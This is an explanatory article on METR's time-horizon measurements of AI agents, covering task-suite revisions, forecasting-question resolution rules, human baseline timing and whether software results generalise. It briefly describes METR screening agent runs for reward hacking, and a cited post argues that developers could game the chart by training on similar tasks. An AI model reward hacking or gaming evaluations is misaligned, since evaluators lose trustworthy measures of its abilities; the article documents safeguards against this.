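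On 8 May, METR reported a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It gave a lower bound because only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so any higher estimate would have depended on a handful of results. The warning that METR added to its chart, 99 days after releasing TH1.1, applied to every later measurement on the suite.

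If METR reports a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", a question with a 14-hour threshold clearly resolves yes, but one with a 24-hour threshold remains unsettled. A question writer who expects a test to saturate should specify what happens if METR publishes only a lower bound. The usual choice is to resolve yes if the bound passes the threshold and otherwise wait for a better measurement.

Other people filled the gap with their own estimates. Naam cites one that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's units and puts the frontier 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. METR's own 80% figure for Mythos Preview in May was 3 hours 6 minutes. The two figures imply a doubling about every 37 days, far faster than any trend METR has published. The conversion probably overestimates the horizon, or at least measures something else. A question that accepts an "equivalent"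 estimate when METR has none could therefore resolve on a number several times larger than METR would have reported.

### TH2, November 2026

No task in TH1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours. TH2, which Kinniment and colleagues introduced on 20 November, added tasks of up to about 200 hours, or five working weeks. Newsroom America reports that the update also added more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement. The update covers public models, including GPT-6 Astra, so a stronger unreleased model does not count towards the record.

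The main difficulty for forecasters is how the two suites are combined. A curve fitted to both the long tasks and TH1.1's 228 tasks would still flatten whenever a model failed a few trivial tasks, as it did for Opus 4.6. A curve fitted only to the long tasks would avoid this, but it would depend almost entirely on estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The two curves could give different horizons for the same model, so a forecasting question about TH2 should specify exactly which figure will resolve it.

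Joining results from the two task suites also makes it harder to judge a forecast afterwards. In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI extended a trend of one doubling every six or seven months and forecast week-long tasks some time in 2027. METR reported a time horizon of about a work week in November 2026. Faster progress explains at least part of the difference, since Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were already ahead of that trend on TH1.1. Determining how much the new tasks contributed would require running the same models on both suites.

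TH2 may not last long either. On TH1.1, measurements became unreliable at 16 hours, about half the length of the longest task. If the same proportion holds, TH2 will stop giving reliable figures at around 100 hours. That is 1.3 doublings from a 40-hour horizon, or a little under five months at the 3.6-month doubling time in the November update. TH2 will therefore probably become unreliable before a question about the record at the end of 2027 resolves.

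### Why some models never get a number

METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure, but it does not promise to measure every model. It prioritizes evaluations that companies or others use to assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes measures a model out of curiosity. After the Mythos result, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a horizon estimate.

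Each measurement takes a lot of work. METR first has to get access to the model, which for an unreleased model means setting up security controls. For an open-weight model, it must find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of the private tasks. Staff then choose a scaffold, fix spurious failures on a small practice set, and launch about a thousand runs on the real tasks. The runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its software breaks or a task needs repair.

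The last stage is a search for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review each flagged run before METR settles its score. This review matters most for the longest tasks, because so few of them decide the result. If reviewers change two or three successes on long tasks to failures, the horizon can fall by hours. METR publishes its raw results and analysis code, but outsiders cannot repeat the review for a new model because most of the tasks are private.

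As a result, METR's record has gaps. METR added no model between 19 December 2025 and 3 February 2026, and none between 20 February and 10 April. If a question closes on 31 December and resolves on what METR has published by then, the outcome depends partly on METR's workload. Manifold's August market allows two extra months for measurement, which removes most of that dependence but doesn't help if METR decides to skip a model.

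### How different wordings would have resolved

A forecasting question might ask whether METR will report a 50% horizon of at least 14 hours. The table shows how that question would have stood after three of METR's announcements under five possible rules.

| Rule | 20 February | 3 March | 8 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate currently on METR's page | Yes | No | Yes |
| Point estimate as first published | Yes | Yes | Yes |
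| Lower end of the 95% interval | No | No | No |
| TH1 only | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| TH1.1 with its original analysis code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Using METR's current point estimate is the easiest rule to apply, since anyone can look it up without exercising judgement. But the answer changed twice in 11 weeks, and only the second change was related to a new model. Using the figure as first published gives a stable answer, but resolves the forecast on a known mistake. A better compromise is to use whatever METR shows 30 days after it first reports the model. This would have included the March correction and delayed the result by only a month. It would have missed the January revision of GPT-5, which came almost six months after the original figure.

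A rule based on the lower end of the interval requires much stronger evidence. With an eight-hour threshold, the forecast would have resolved yes in February using the point estimate for Opus 4.6, but only in May using the lower end, which reached 8.5 hours for Mythos Preview. This rule is also less affected by saturation, because a shortage of long tasks mainly inflates the upper end. For Opus 4.6, the point estimate was 2.3 times the lower end, while the upper end was 5.5 times the point estimate.

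The lower end has its own weakness, because METR can raise it by adding tasks. When TH1.1 replaced TH1, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, but the lower end rose by 55%, from 110 minutes to 170, because METR had more evidence about the same model. The rule suits someone who wants to know when METR has shown that a capability exists, but it is a poor choice for tracking how fast capabilities grow.

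Tying a question to a frozen suite such as TH1.1 protects it from new tasks and keeps results from different months comparable. But the March correction happened within TH1.1, so the writer would have had to freeze the analysis code as well, including the error. The larger problem is that METR moves to new suites. Within a year of TH1's release, METR did not publish a TH1 figure for Opus 4.6, so a question tied to that suite would have had no figure to resolve on. A frozen suite works for a question that lasts a few months and has a threshold well below the ceiling, but a longer question is likely to be cancelled.

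Alternatively, a forecasting question can name a successor in advance, for instance "TH1.1 or any suite that METR presents as its replacement". The question can then still be resolved after the tasks change, but any jump caused by the change counts toward the result. The AI 2026 Forecasting Survey tries to limit the jump by requiring the successor's tasks to be comparably difficult at the same horizon length. It is unclear whether even METR's modest revision from TH1 to TH1.1 would meet that requirement, since it raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

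A resolver could adjust for a new task suite by comparing results for models that METR has run on both the old and new suites. Statisticians do something similar when they change the basket of goods in a price index, measuring the same period with both baskets. For the five 2025 models in the first table, the median ratio of the TH1.1 horizon to the TH1 horizon was 1.18, so the resolver would divide new results by 1.18 before comparing them with an old threshold. The correction would be rough, because the five ratios ranged from 1.07 to 1.55. It also depends on METR re-running enough recent models, which it has no obligation to do.

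A revision that changes every horizon by the same percentage doesn't affect questions about the doubling time. If METR made every horizon 30% longer, the trend line would move up without getting steeper. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the reanalysis, while horizons changed far more. But a revision that changes the horizons of old and new models by different percentages does change the slope, as TH1.1 did. This risk is greatest when a 12-month window contains results from two suites. Suppose that horizons double every four months, or three times a year, and that a new suite raises only the last model's horizon by 55%. A calculation from the first and last models would then give 3.6 doublings in the year and a doubling time of 3.3 months.

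For most purposes, the best available rule for resolving a forecast is to use METR's headline figure after a 30-day wait, with a named successor and thresholds at least a factor of two apart. Wide spacing protects against revisions better than any added clause. The March correction was a 17% cut, and TH1.1 raised estimates for recent models by 7% to 55%, so none of these revisions was large enough to move an estimate across two thresholds.

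### Should METR retire the time horizon or extend it?

*You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues for extending the task suite. Tasks are most informative when a model succeeds on about half its attempts, and most tasks in TH1.1 are the wrong length for that. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of attempts at the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, which provides almost no information about whether its horizon is eight hours or 30. The post therefore asks for many more tasks of between 16 hours and five days. The long tasks added in TH1.1 cut the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Extending the suite also preserves a record that goes back to 2019.

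A commenter on the post argued that the original measure would at some point no longer be worth maintaining. METR spent several researcher-years collecting the incomplete human times for HCAST and RE-Bench, and the commenter expected the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length. Longer tasks are also less realistic, because most real work that takes more than 16 hours is not self-contained. The commenter thought METR might soon be able to tell whether AI was making people ten times as productive, but not whether horizons had passed 200 hours.

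METR's experience with MirrorCode, a set of tasks it built with Epoch AI, supports this. In one task, Opus 4.6 recreated a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI believes would take an engineer weeks. According to LawrenceC, models had partly saturated MirrorCode before its developers finished it, and its tasks were also less representative of those in the existing suite. In March, Cotra had likewise doubted that METR's staff could create similar software tasks hard enough to measure agents' true horizons.

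TH2 shows that METR could still extend the scale, but with estimated times and a broader mix of work, so the extended scale is only partly the same measure. Nguyen and Fithian sensibly suggest that readers interpret the new horizons together with plots that check whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. If those checks support this, extending the scale is worthwhile for forecasts of a year or less, because most of the replacements under discussion are not measured in human hours and would make existing thresholds meaningless.

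Longer forecasts need a plan in case METR stops measuring time horizons. Metaculus's question about Gemini 2.5 Pro stays open until 2041, and METR replaced or extended its task suite twice in the question's first 17 months.

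## How much does the number depend on the human completion times?

METR states every time horizon in human hours, so any error in the human completion times carries over into the horizon. If every baseliner had taken twice as long, every agent's horizon would be twice as long, even if the agents did nothing differently. A forecaster therefore needs to know who the baseliners are, how METR turns their attempts into task lengths, and how many of the lengths are guesses.

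### What METR pays baseliners to do

Most baseliners are contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. For TH1, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours. On HCAST tasks, baseliners work in the same computing environment as the agent, and METR records their screen and sound to prevent cheating. METR pays them for up to eight hours per task and adds bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

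The rules differed for the other two sources. On RE-Bench, baseliners had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. They could use AI tools, so the average score that METR takes as its cut-off may be too high, which would make agents look slightly worse than they are. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a custom web application that stopped the clock when they chose an answer, because the usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, too much for a task that takes two seconds.

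Some of the recorded time has little to do with a task's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all the recordings, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to forward a network port. An AI agent can usually recall such facts immediately. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are roughly equally hard for AI agents, and this overhead may help explain why.

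### From attempts to a task length

METR typically has about four human attempts at each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, for three times it is the cube root, and so on. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits data in which taking twice as long as usual is about as common as taking half as long, which is roughly how baseliners' times behave. It also predicts AI agents' success better than the ordinary average does. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR, estimates that using the ordinary average would make human times about 25% longer.

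People take very different amounts of time to complete the same task. METR estimates that 80% of single successful attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging reduces this noise. By the same estimate, the geometric mean of two successful attempts would be within a factor of two of the true length 80% of the time, and the mean of four within a factor of about 1.65. Two successes per task is often the realistic number, because only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded.

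METR leaves failed human attempts out of the calculation, partly because Kwa and colleagues would have needed many more attempts to work out how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI agent. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others seemed to have got bored or been interrupted. The pay gave struggling baseliners a reason to guess quickly or give up, because they could earn more by moving on to an easier task.

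METR leaves failed attempts out when it averages human completion times, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third gives up after six. METR would record a length of 2.8 hours. If the third person would have finished eventually, the geometric mean of all three times would be at least 3.6 hours. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be largest on long tasks, where the human success rate is often below 50%, and say it may lead METR to underestimate the pace of AI progress.

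Kwa suggests that survival analysis could make use of the failed attempts. Medical statisticians use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial and they know only a minimum survival time for those patients. Similarly, a failed attempt of six hours would count as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. But the standard method assumes that people quit for reasons unrelated to how long they would have needed. Baseliners probably quit most often when they are stuck, and someone without the right expertise might never have finished.

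Kwa and colleagues also measured the human baseliners' 50% horizon the way METR measures an AI agent's, counting every failure. It was about 1.5 hours, even though METR would pay the baseliners for eight. This figure is a poor guide to human ability because a different bonus scheme would change it, and Kwa and colleagues considered it artificially low. An agent's horizon is based on the completion times of people who succeeded, so a two-hour horizon doesn't show that the agent is better than a professional engineer.

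### Tasks that nobody has timed

For 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, METR has no usable baselines and relies on an expert's estimate of the human completion time. Among tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for six of 14 in TH1 but only five of 31 in TH1.1. The measured share fell just as the best agents' horizons came to depend on these tasks. Cotra gave this as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

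METR can check its estimates on tasks that people later completed under timed conditions. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take five hours or 50. METR revises the human times as it learns more, and it changed them for 26 existing tasks in the move to TH1.1.

Cost is the main obstacle to timing more people. Two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post. If half the attempts failed, getting two successes per task would cost twice as much. Two attempts at a 200-hour task, the longest kind in TH2, would cost about $125,000 at the same rate of a little over $300 an hour. METR reportedly recruited experts at $200 to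 $350 an hour and has formal baselines for only three TH2 tasks.

Because estimates of human completion times contain errors, the tasks listed as longest will include many that someone overestimated. METR therefore thinks that most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than listed, and that this inflates the best agents' 50% horizons.

METR estimated the effect in two ways. It capped every task at eight hours, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. It also added noise to the human times, observed how much the horizons grew, and extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise. This suggested that the best models' horizons would be about 30% shorter, which would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to about eight and a half. METR could not rule out any cut between zero and 60%, because the method extrapolates to a lower level of noise than METR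 can observe.

### Whose two hours?

Even when a task is timed perfectly, its length depends on who does it. A two-hour task is one that takes a newcomer to the project two hours, and METR accepts that an expert with the context of a normal job would probably need less time.

Kwa and colleagues tested the difference on real work from one of METR's own code repositories. They took five issues, which are requests to fix or change something in the code, and split one in two. The repository's maintainers, who are METR staff, had already resolved these issues, and METR asked outside baseliners to attempt them too. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work. A score of 1 meant they could accept the change as it was, 0.75 meant it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 meant it needed small corrections first. The table shows the four issues for which the paper gives times for both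 groups.

| Issue | Maintainer | Baseliner | Ratio | Baseliner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The AI agents' results matched the baseliners' times much better than the maintainers' times. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten Python files, and a maintainer did it in less than five minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed it in all of about 30 attempts. Since o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, that would be surprising for a five-minute task, but much less so for a task of an hour and a half. However, the baseliners often struggled because they didn't know the tools, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase.

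If the ratios held for long tasks, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to between two and seven hours of a maintainer's time. That is probably too pessimistic. In all four cases the baseliner needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code than a constant multiple. An extra hour and a half makes little difference to a 40-hour task. But all four cases came from a single repository, and Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often need weeks at a company before they contribute anything of value. In a large, old codebase, the gap could stay wide even for week-long jobs.

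If newcomers need a fixed amount of extra time, the choice between newcomers and maintainers also affects how fast horizons seem to grow. Suppose a newcomer always needs 75 minutes more than a maintainer. When an agent's horizon doubles from two hours to four in newcomer time, which METR uses, it nearly quadruples in maintainer time, from 45 minutes to 165. When it doubles from 20 hours to 40 in newcomer time, it also roughly doubles in maintainer time.

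### The reanalysis of November 2026

On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis of METR's data. Unlike METR's standard calculation, it accounted for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the use of estimates where no one had succeeded. It then calculated how the resulting uncertainty affected the time horizons and, through them, the doubling time. The table shows the main results.

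| Change to the human times | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each task's time | confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Count failed attempts | horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Make every time wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ | horizons change by a factor of 2.3, up or down |

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

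Errors in the completion times of individual tasks have little effect on the horizon because they are largely independent. If one task takes longer than METR thinks and another takes less time, the fitted curve hardly moves. But an error shared by all the tasks doesn't cancel out. A shared error of up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 anywhere from five to 28 hours.

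The factor of 2.3 is a sensitivity test, not an estimate of the error in METR's times. METR's own noise analysis gives a similar figure for the variation between people, a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about 2.2. The test therefore shows roughly what would happen if METR replaced its baseliners with people who were all unusually fast or all unusually slow. Kwa accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. Horizons measured in their hours would be shorter, though neither measurement would be wrong. A forecaster who wants to know when AI agents will match such engineers still has to convert METR's horizons into those engineers' hours.

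The result for failed attempts points to a real bias, and correcting for it would cut horizons by 30%. METR's correction for noisy task lengths would then raise them by 28% to 47%, leaving them between 10% lower and 3% higher than METR reports. The two corrections nearly cancel partly by luck, given how uncertain the 30% is, and they may overlap. Still, the combined result suggests that the human times don't make METR's figures obviously too high or too low.

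METR may assign its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. If it does, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than METR's trend shows. ErnestScribbler thinks this could change the doubling time and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

### Why the doubling time is sturdier than the horizon

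The success rate predicted by the logistic curve depends only on the ratio of the agent's horizon to the length of the task. If every true completion time is c times the recorded one, multiplying every horizon by c keeps these ratios, and so the predicted success rates, the same. The corrected horizons are therefore c times the old ones, and the doubling time doesn't change.

An error of this kind moves a forecast date by a fixed amount. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 28% to 47% rise from counting failed attempts equals 1.3 to 2 months of progress, and a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months. An error in the doubling time shifts a long forecast much more. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes and horizons double every 218 days, so AI agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true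 horizon were half as long, that date would slip by only 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

The doubling time does change if the error depends on the length of the task. A simple way to describe such an error is with a power:

true time = c × (recorded time)^k

Taking logarithms gives:

log₂(true horizon) = log₂ c + k × log₂(recorded horizon)

Each time the recorded horizon doubles, its base-2 logarithm rises by 1, but the logarithm of the true horizon rises by only k. The true doubling time is therefore the measured one divided by k. If k is 0.9, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to a true one of 4.0 months.

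Even a large error in the times for long tasks changes the doubling time only modestly. Suppose the true time for a task, in hours, is METR's time raised to the power k = 0.9, so that METR's times are correct for one-hour tasks. A task recorded as 40 hours would really take about 28, an overestimate of about 45%, but the doubling time would be off by only a tenth. Kwa makes a similar point about the long-run trend. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If METR's times for the longest tasks were twice as long as they should be, relative to the shortest, the tasks would really span only about 12 doublings, and a seven-month doubling time would become about 7.6 months.

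The protection is much weaker over a short period. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, the published horizon rose from a little over two hours to about a work week, or roughly four doublings. If the estimated lengths of the long tasks are again too high by a factor of two relative to the two-hour ones, only three of those doublings are real. The doubling time is then 4.8 months instead of 3.6, and much of the apparent acceleration comes from errors in people's estimates of task length. If METR has underestimated the long tasks by the same factor, there were five doublings, one every 2.9 months.

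This problem arose in practice when Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a set of issues from large open-source projects. The human times were annotators' estimates for an engineer who had had a few hours to get to know the code. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators may have underestimated how long contractors take, and by a larger factor on the easiest issues. That would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth too fast. To explain the whole difference, the annotators' times would have to grow roughly as the square of the contractors' times, a k of about 0.5. The maintainers in METR's repository differed from the baseliners even more sharply. Issue 8 took a maintainer four times as long as issue 1, but took a baseliner only 1.4 times as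 long.

Timing a few more long tasks would give METR only a rough check on its estimates. Suppose the estimates for TH2 are as noisy as those METR has checked, and METR gets two successful baselines for each task it times. With three tasks, it would know the average error in its estimates only to within a factor of about 2.4, at 80% confidence, which is too imprecise to rule out the factor-of-two error in this example. With ten tasks the factor would be about 1.6, and with 30 about 1.3. At 100 hours per attempt, the successful baselines for 30 tasks would take 6,000 hours, not counting failed attempts.

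## Does a software-heavy task suite say anything about other work?

Even if METR had timed every task perfectly, its horizons would describe only the kind of work in its suite. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people who share METR's chart often imply or state that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion would follow only if progress on METR's tasks carried over to other jobs.

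### What the tasks are

Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 157 come from HCAST (69%), 66 from SWAA (29%) and five from RE-Bench (2%). HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. SWAA tasks are small steps in software work, and RE-Bench tasks are machine-learning research.

In one SWAA task, which takes a few seconds, the agent is given a list of four files and picks the one most likely to contain a password. In a 56-minute HCAST task, it gets example files in two data formats, works out the rules for converting one into the other, and writes a Python script to do the conversion. In one eight-hour RE-Bench problem, it gets a language model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) and has to restore as much of the model's original performance as it can.

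The subject matter changes with task length. SWAA supplies the tasks that take under a minute. According to *How to game the METR plot*, most HCAST tasks that take between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. RE-Bench's seven problems made up half of the 14 tasks in TH1 that took eight hours or more. As models improve, their horizons therefore come to depend on different skills.

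An agent can do every HCAST task by typing commands and editing text. Most of the tasks don't involve images because, according to Kwa and colleagues, current models are better with text. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, says it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Such tasks stay useful longer than easy ones and give results sooner than impossible ones. But choosing them favours skills that are about to improve, so horizons may grow faster on METR's suite than on work in general.

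### Why METR uses tasks that a program can score

The task suite is mostly software partly because software tasks are easier to grade automatically, and having people grade every run would be slow and expensive. A program can check whether a script converts a file correctly, but it can't reliably judge a short story. David Rein, a METR researcher and the lead author of HCAST, gave two further reasons for the focus on software in the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR worries most about catastrophic risks from AI systems that are good at software, cybersecurity and AI research, so it wants to measure those abilities directly. AI companies also concentrate on these fields.

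Rein accepted the companies' focus as a legitimate objection, because horizons in the fields they focus on overstate what AI can do elsewhere. But if the training methods that work for software are general, companies could apply them to other fields once that became profitable, and software would be an early indicator for other work. Rein said it was an open question how far the methods generalise.

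### How METR measured horizons in other fields

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) examines whether other fields show the same trend. METR ran almost no new experiments and used nine existing tests for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find published scores for many models. It then fitted the same logistic curve as for its own tasks, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

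Many tests have only one published overall score per model, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and looked for the horizon at which the curve predicts the model's actual score. For example, if half the tasks in a test take four minutes, half take 16, and a model scores 60%, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of about 13 minutes.

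This method becomes unreliable when a model does very well. A score of 95% on the same test would give a horizon of almost five hours, although no task in the test takes longer than 16 minutes. If the true slope were 1.2, the horizon would be only one hour. METR saw this with LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Its slope is much steeper than 0.6, so the method greatly overstated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

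METR got these results:

| Field | Tests | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | TH1, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | – | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | no meaningful figure | – |

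METR found exponential or slightly faster growth in every field where it could fit a trend, and horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test agents on everyday tasks in computer programs and on websites, horizons in March 2025 were about two minutes, roughly 50 times shorter than in software. Because the growth rates were similar, METR described computer use as about two years behind software. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each.

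METR calculated the time horizon for driving differently. It converted the average distance between the times a Tesla driver had to take over into driving time, then multiplied that by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If takeovers are equally likely at any moment, the chance of driving for time t without one is exp(−t/m), where m is the average time between takeovers. That chance is one half when t is about 0.69m.

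The human times behind these results are rough. For MATH, Kwa attempted 28 questions and got 24 right. The LiveCodeBench times come from Kwa's memory of practising for job interviews: eight minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. METR therefore treats the result for any single test as noisy, but these errors are far too small to explain a 40-fold gap between software and computer use.

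It is less clear that task length explains much of the gap. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found that more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent that can't click accurately will fail short tasks as well as long ones, and better clicking could lengthen its horizon very quickly. METR notes that inaccurate clicking may not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's code instead of looking at the screen.

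### Later measurements

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of about two hours on METR's software tasks. According to Kwa, its horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, or about 60 times shorter. Horizons can also be much longer on other work than on software. Epoch AI points out that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read, and METR cites a suggestion that chess programs may have horizons of years.

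Some of METR's 2025 figures are hard to update. If the horizon for computer use has doubled every four months since March 2025, it would have grown from two minutes to about an hour by November 2026. OSWorld's tasks are too short to test this, since they take people a median of about 112 seconds. Similarly, a METR researcher commenting on *How to game the METR plot* in December 2025 said that models had already saturated the MATH and AIME problems.

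METR's November 2026 update included one task far from software, scoring philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at it. This result is not a time horizon, but it fits a pattern in the 2025 results. Software, contest mathematics and multiple-choice science had similar horizons, but all three have answers that a program can check, so the similarity is weak evidence about fields without such answers. METR also notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these tests mostly leave out.

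### When longer tasks are not harder

To calculate a horizon for a new field, researchers first have to show that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI agents. METR checked this wherever it had separate scores for individual tasks or groups of tasks. It left a test out of its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The usual figure on METR's own suite is about 1.8.

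Questions about videos failed this check. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability. One possible explanation was that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. To test this, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time the relevant footage doubled in length, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

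METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't take more steps to answer. Someone debugging a program for eight hours has to get many things right in a row, and each is a chance to fail. A question about a film may depend on only two or three scenes, however long the film is.

SWE-Lancer is a more troubling case because it tests software work. OpenAI built it from about 1,400 freelance programming jobs on Upwork, for which clients had paid more than a million dollars in total. A job's price should be a fair guide to the hours it takes, yet a job's price range did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded. METR found this surprising because the skills seem close to those in HCAST. Kwa later wrote that he still did not know the reason.

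There are two main explanations. Prices may be a poor guide to how long jobs take, since clients also pay for urgency or rare expertise. In that case, SWE-Lancer's results would not be evidence for or against METR's method. Alternatively, expensive jobs may take longer but be no harder for an AI agent. Length would then be a much worse measure of difficulty on ordinary paid work than on METR's tasks, and an employer could not use a longer horizon to decide which jobs to hand over. Timing people on a sample of the jobs would help show which explanation is right. Until someone does, METR recommends reporting the share of the money a model earns on SWE-Lancer, without converting it into a horizon.

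Difficulty also varies among tasks of the same length. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, compared multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Each might take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR leaves out expertise on purpose. Models could already answer science questions at doctoral level while struggling with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR wanted to measure the ability that models lacked, which Rein loosely described as carrying out many actions in a row.

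### The objection about 14 tasks

During 2025 the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this was far too little evidence for the investment decisions and research priorities people based on the chart. The topics were also public, because the HCAST paper describes every task. A company that wanted a longer horizon could write similar tasks or buy them from a data supplier, then train on them.

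In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at only 59 minutes because the model failed every task of two to four hours. There were just six of those, and most were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic had avoided training the model to hack because others could misuse the skill. If so, METR's estimate was low partly because of a safety decision unrelated to how long the model could keep working on a problem.

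Small differences in scores also become large differences in horizons. By one commenter's figures, o3 scored 66% on TH1 overall, GPT-5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%. On the same suite, Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. The post also suggests that the logistic curve almost guarantees the exponential trend.

A METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, answered that last point well by fitting a different curve to each model's results and still finding exponential growth. The staff member attributed this to METR's tasks being spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of length and models' scores rising at a steady rate. If models had stopped improving, any of these curves would have shown it. Another commenter removed the SWAA tasks and found that success fell with task length at almost the same rate, although length explained only 51%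 of the variation in success, down from 83%. That drop is expected because the remaining tasks are more alike in length, so length can explain less of the variation.

These replies support the long-run trend on METR's tasks but don't address which subjects those tasks cover. One of the founding paper's authors agreed that the number and distribution of tasks was one of the main reasons people overrate the time horizon.

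METR's later comparison of public and private tasks addresses part of the objection. If developers had trained on the public tasks, models should have done unusually well on them, and removing them should have shortened the horizons. Only Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell sharply, and METR traced the fall mainly to RE-Bench, although 28 of the 34 public tasks come from HCAST. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in half its runs on the scrambled embeddings problem and none of its runs on another, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on both.

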